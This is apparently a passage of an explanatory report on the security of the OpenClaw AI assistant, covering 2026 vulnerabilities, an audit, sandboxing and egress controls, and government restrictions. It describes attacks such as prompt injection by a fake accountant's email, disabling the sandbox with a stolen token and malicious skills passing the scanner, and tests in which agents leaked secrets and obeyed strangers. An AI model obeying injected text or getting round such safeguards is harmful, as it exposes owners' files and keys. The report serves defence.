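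CVE-2026-44115 also came from a gap between checking and acting. OpenClaw checked a command before the shell had filled in its variables, so a command could pass the check and then print a secret key. In CVE-2026-44118, a local program with a valid token could claim to be acting for the owner, and OpenClaw didn't check the claim against the program's actual login.

All four flaws weakened limits on the damage an attacker could do. The two file flaws mattered most to owners who had added a sandbox, because without one, an attacker who controls the assistant can usually reach the owner's files anyway.

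The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) gives a second score of 6.3 for the worst flaw, which would make it medium instead of critical. Cyera also cites counts of exposed gateways from two search engines, about 65,000 from Shodan and 180,000 from ZoomEye. These counts are a poor guide to how many owners were at risk, because the attack starts inside the sandbox and could also work on a gateway that listens only on loopback, if the assistant reads a hostile message.

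Cyera says OpenClaw released the fixes on 23 April, and The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* gives the version as 2026.4.22. Owners therefore had about three weeks to update before Cyera published its account on 15 May.

OpenClaw had recently repaired a similar timing fault in a function for reading remote files. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41296* (2026) lists the fault as affecting versions before 2026.3.31, and CISA recorded no known exploitation. This case supports the researchers' complaint that OpenClaw repaired checks one at a time.

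Four flaws in one product don't justify the conclusion in IANS's *'Claw Chain' Attack Turns OpenClaw Sandbox Into Launchpad for Full Compromise* (2026) that agent sandboxes "are not a reliable security boundary". A repaired sandbox still blocks many attacks that would succeed without one, but an owner shouldn't rely on it as the only protection for valuable files.

### The Trail of Bits audit

Trail of Bits later audited OpenClaw under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of OpenClaw's announcement of 21 September, lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which 2 were rated high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. OpenClaw fixed "all actionable issues" in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 LTS, according to the summary, which doesn't explain what "actionable" excludes.

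Some of the faults resemble earlier ones. OpenClaw sometimes checked one resource then acted on another, as in Claw Chain. It also used several internal names for the same thing and lost track of permissions when a request passed through several steps. A long-running agent could keep access after the owner had revoked it.

On 26 September, stack.watch listed a similar flaw in ClawHub. It let the original publisher of an organisation's skill transfer or delete the skill even after losing their rights in that organisation. An attacker who controlled a trusted skill's name could reach people who would not install a skill from a stranger.

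The audit is encouraging because specialists searched the code and the project repaired what they found. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers review findings before maintainers see them, which should filter out many of the invalid reports that OpenClaw complained about. But the audit's total of 24 can't be compared directly with the earlier 470, because many researchers contributed to that total and OpenClaw had already repaired many flaws before the audit ended. To measure progress, auditors would have to repeat a similar search on later versions.

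OpenAI, a sponsor, also has an interest in OpenClaw. It gives the project free use of its models and security tools, and Peter Steinberger runs a team at OpenAI. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but a detailed report from the auditors would be stronger evidence than the project's own account.

### Changes in how OpenClaw works

OpenClaw also changed how it develops and releases its software. It moved features out of the core program into plugins, so fewer installations carry code they don't need. A second employee now helps Steinberger with releases, and automated tests run on every proposed change. These steps should reduce new mistakes, but OpenClaw gives no measurements of their effect.

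OpenClaw said it was replacing stored secrets with references so that keys wouldn't end up in prompts, logs or the assistant's state. Its September documentation still described login tokens stored in plain text in the database, so this work was at best incomplete.

Checking skills has also proved difficult. In one month, the team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub, including about 460 appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. Trail of Bits also reports that it got malicious skills past the scanner. More recently, OpenClaw announced that Tencent's AIG is now also used to review every skill and plugin uploaded to the registry.

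In tests by Shapira and colleagues, agents leaked secrets and obeyed strangers. OpenClaw disputes the conclusions people drew from these tests, objecting that the researchers disabled safeguards and gave the agents administrator rights, broad shell access and no sandbox. The administrator rights were unusual, but OpenClaw's sandbox was optional throughout this period, and by July its default settings let the assistant run commands without approval. The test setup was therefore closer to an ordinary installation than OpenClaw suggests.

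### Isolation from outside the assistant

A sandbox that OpenClaw manages depends on OpenClaw's code and settings. In January, depthfirst showed that someone with a stolen token could turn the sandbox off. Limits enforced by a separate system can remain in place even if an attacker takes over the assistant.

#### A separate machine and separate accounts

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (February 2026) describes OpenClaw as "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation". Microsoft recommends a separate computer or virtual machine with no sensitive data and with accounts created only for the assistant. It also advises owners to restrict outgoing connections, check the assistant's saved instructions for changes, and reinstall it regularly. It adds that the right decision for most organisations may be not to use OpenClaw at all.

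On such a machine, the fake accountant can't obtain the tax return by email, but can still make the assistant reveal messages the owner has forwarded or save false instructions in its memory.

Rebuilding the machine can remove malware. Microsoft also suggests backing up the assistant's workspace, but a backup made after the attack could bring the false instructions back. The owner therefore has to check the backup before restoring it.

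A virtual machine offers less separation than a second computer. Trail of Bits warns that people can no longer assume that a virtual machine alone will contain "a sufficiently advanced AI agent". A separate computer avoids that risk, but the assistant may still be able to reach other devices on the same network.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* announced an early preview of a feature that isolates agents by restricting the files and networks available to code an AI model has written. OpenClaw later announced that Microsoft Autopilot is built on OpenClaw. This gives Microsoft an interest in OpenClaw's success, but it doesn't contradict the February advice, which concerned people running the assistant themselves on ordinary computers.

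#### NemoClaw and limits on outgoing traffic

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the whole assistant inside OpenShell, which controls the assistant's access to files and networks. *Installing NVIDIA NemoClaw Securely*, a guide by yisusvii on a personal blog, dates the early preview to 16 March and describes the software as alpha, meaning unfinished.

NemoClaw blocks outgoing connections that aren't on an approved list. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) says the default list includes Anthropic, GitHub, ClawHub, Telegram and the npm code registry. The owner can approve others. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* says the owner can also control which programs may use each connection, but that data could leave through any permitted destination.

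These rules could stop the assistant from uploading the tax return to an unknown server at the fake accountant's request, but not necessarily from emailing it. If the owner wants the assistant to send mail, the list has to include the mail service, which carries messages to both the real accountant and the fake one. To tell them apart, the owner would need a separate rule about recipients or would have to approve each message.

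NVIDIA (2026) claims that even an assistant under an attacker's influence can't loosen NemoClaw's policy, because the software locks its configuration and file restrictions when it creates the sandbox. If so, an attacker couldn't turn the protection off as depthfirst did. But the attacker could still use every file and connection that the policy allows, and an owner who approves requests without reading them could widen the policy.

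NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope* puts prompt injection first among the problems that NemoClaw leaves to OpenClaw. NemoClaw also leaves OpenClaw to control who may message the assistant and to check whether a skill is safe. NVIDIA writes that OpenClaw "detects and neutralizes" injection attempts by looking for known phrases and marking outside text. This claim is much too strong, since the OpenClaw project itself treats the problem as unsolved and marking outside text had little effect in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

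NVIDIA's description of OpenClaw may also be out of date. It says that the built-in skill scanner blocks installation by default when it has serious findings, but OpenClaw had dropped that default by July. An owner who relied on the description could wrongly believe that this protection was active.

#### Keeping the real keys outside

Thoughtworks describes Gondolin, a tool that gives the assistant's virtual machine placeholders instead of real API keys and inserts the real key only when a request leaves the machine. An attacker who copies the assistant's files therefore gets only placeholders. The fake accountant's email could still make the assistant send a message, because Gondolin would supply the real key for that request.

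All these measures make the assistant harder to use. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* warns that even experienced organisations will struggle to make OpenClaw both safe and useful. SecurityWeek reports that Alex Polyakov, the founder of Adversa AI, gave up hoping that warnings would solve the problem and released SecureClaw, a free tool that audits an installation. The audit can catch mistakes in the settings, but it doesn't solve prompt injection.

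### Government warnings and restrictions

In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that some employees could not install it on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network.

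Bloomberg's sources were unnamed, and *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The reported notices ranged from warnings to prohibitions for certain employees, although Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* describes the measures as a ban. The Tom's Hardware article also cites the South China Morning Post's report that the industry ministry's vulnerability database had published security guidelines and that the central bank had issued a separate warning about AI in finance.

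Keeping the assistant off an office computer protects the files and logged-in accounts on that computer, whatever OpenClaw's default settings are. It offers less protection when an employee runs the assistant at home or on a rented server and gives it work passwords. The restrictions applied to particular workplaces and did not prevent Chinese companies from working on OpenClaw. Tencent supplied full-time maintainers and set up a direct channel for its security team to share vulnerabilities with the project.

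Other official bodies focused on known flaws. BeyondMachines' *Over 60 Security Vulnerabilities Resolved in AI Assistant OpenClaw* reported that CERT-Bund, part of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, had catalogued more than 60 flaws that OpenClaw had patched. The article told owners to install version 2026.2.14 or later. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* warned of the four flaws reported by Cyera and repeated Cyera's figures for exposed gateways.
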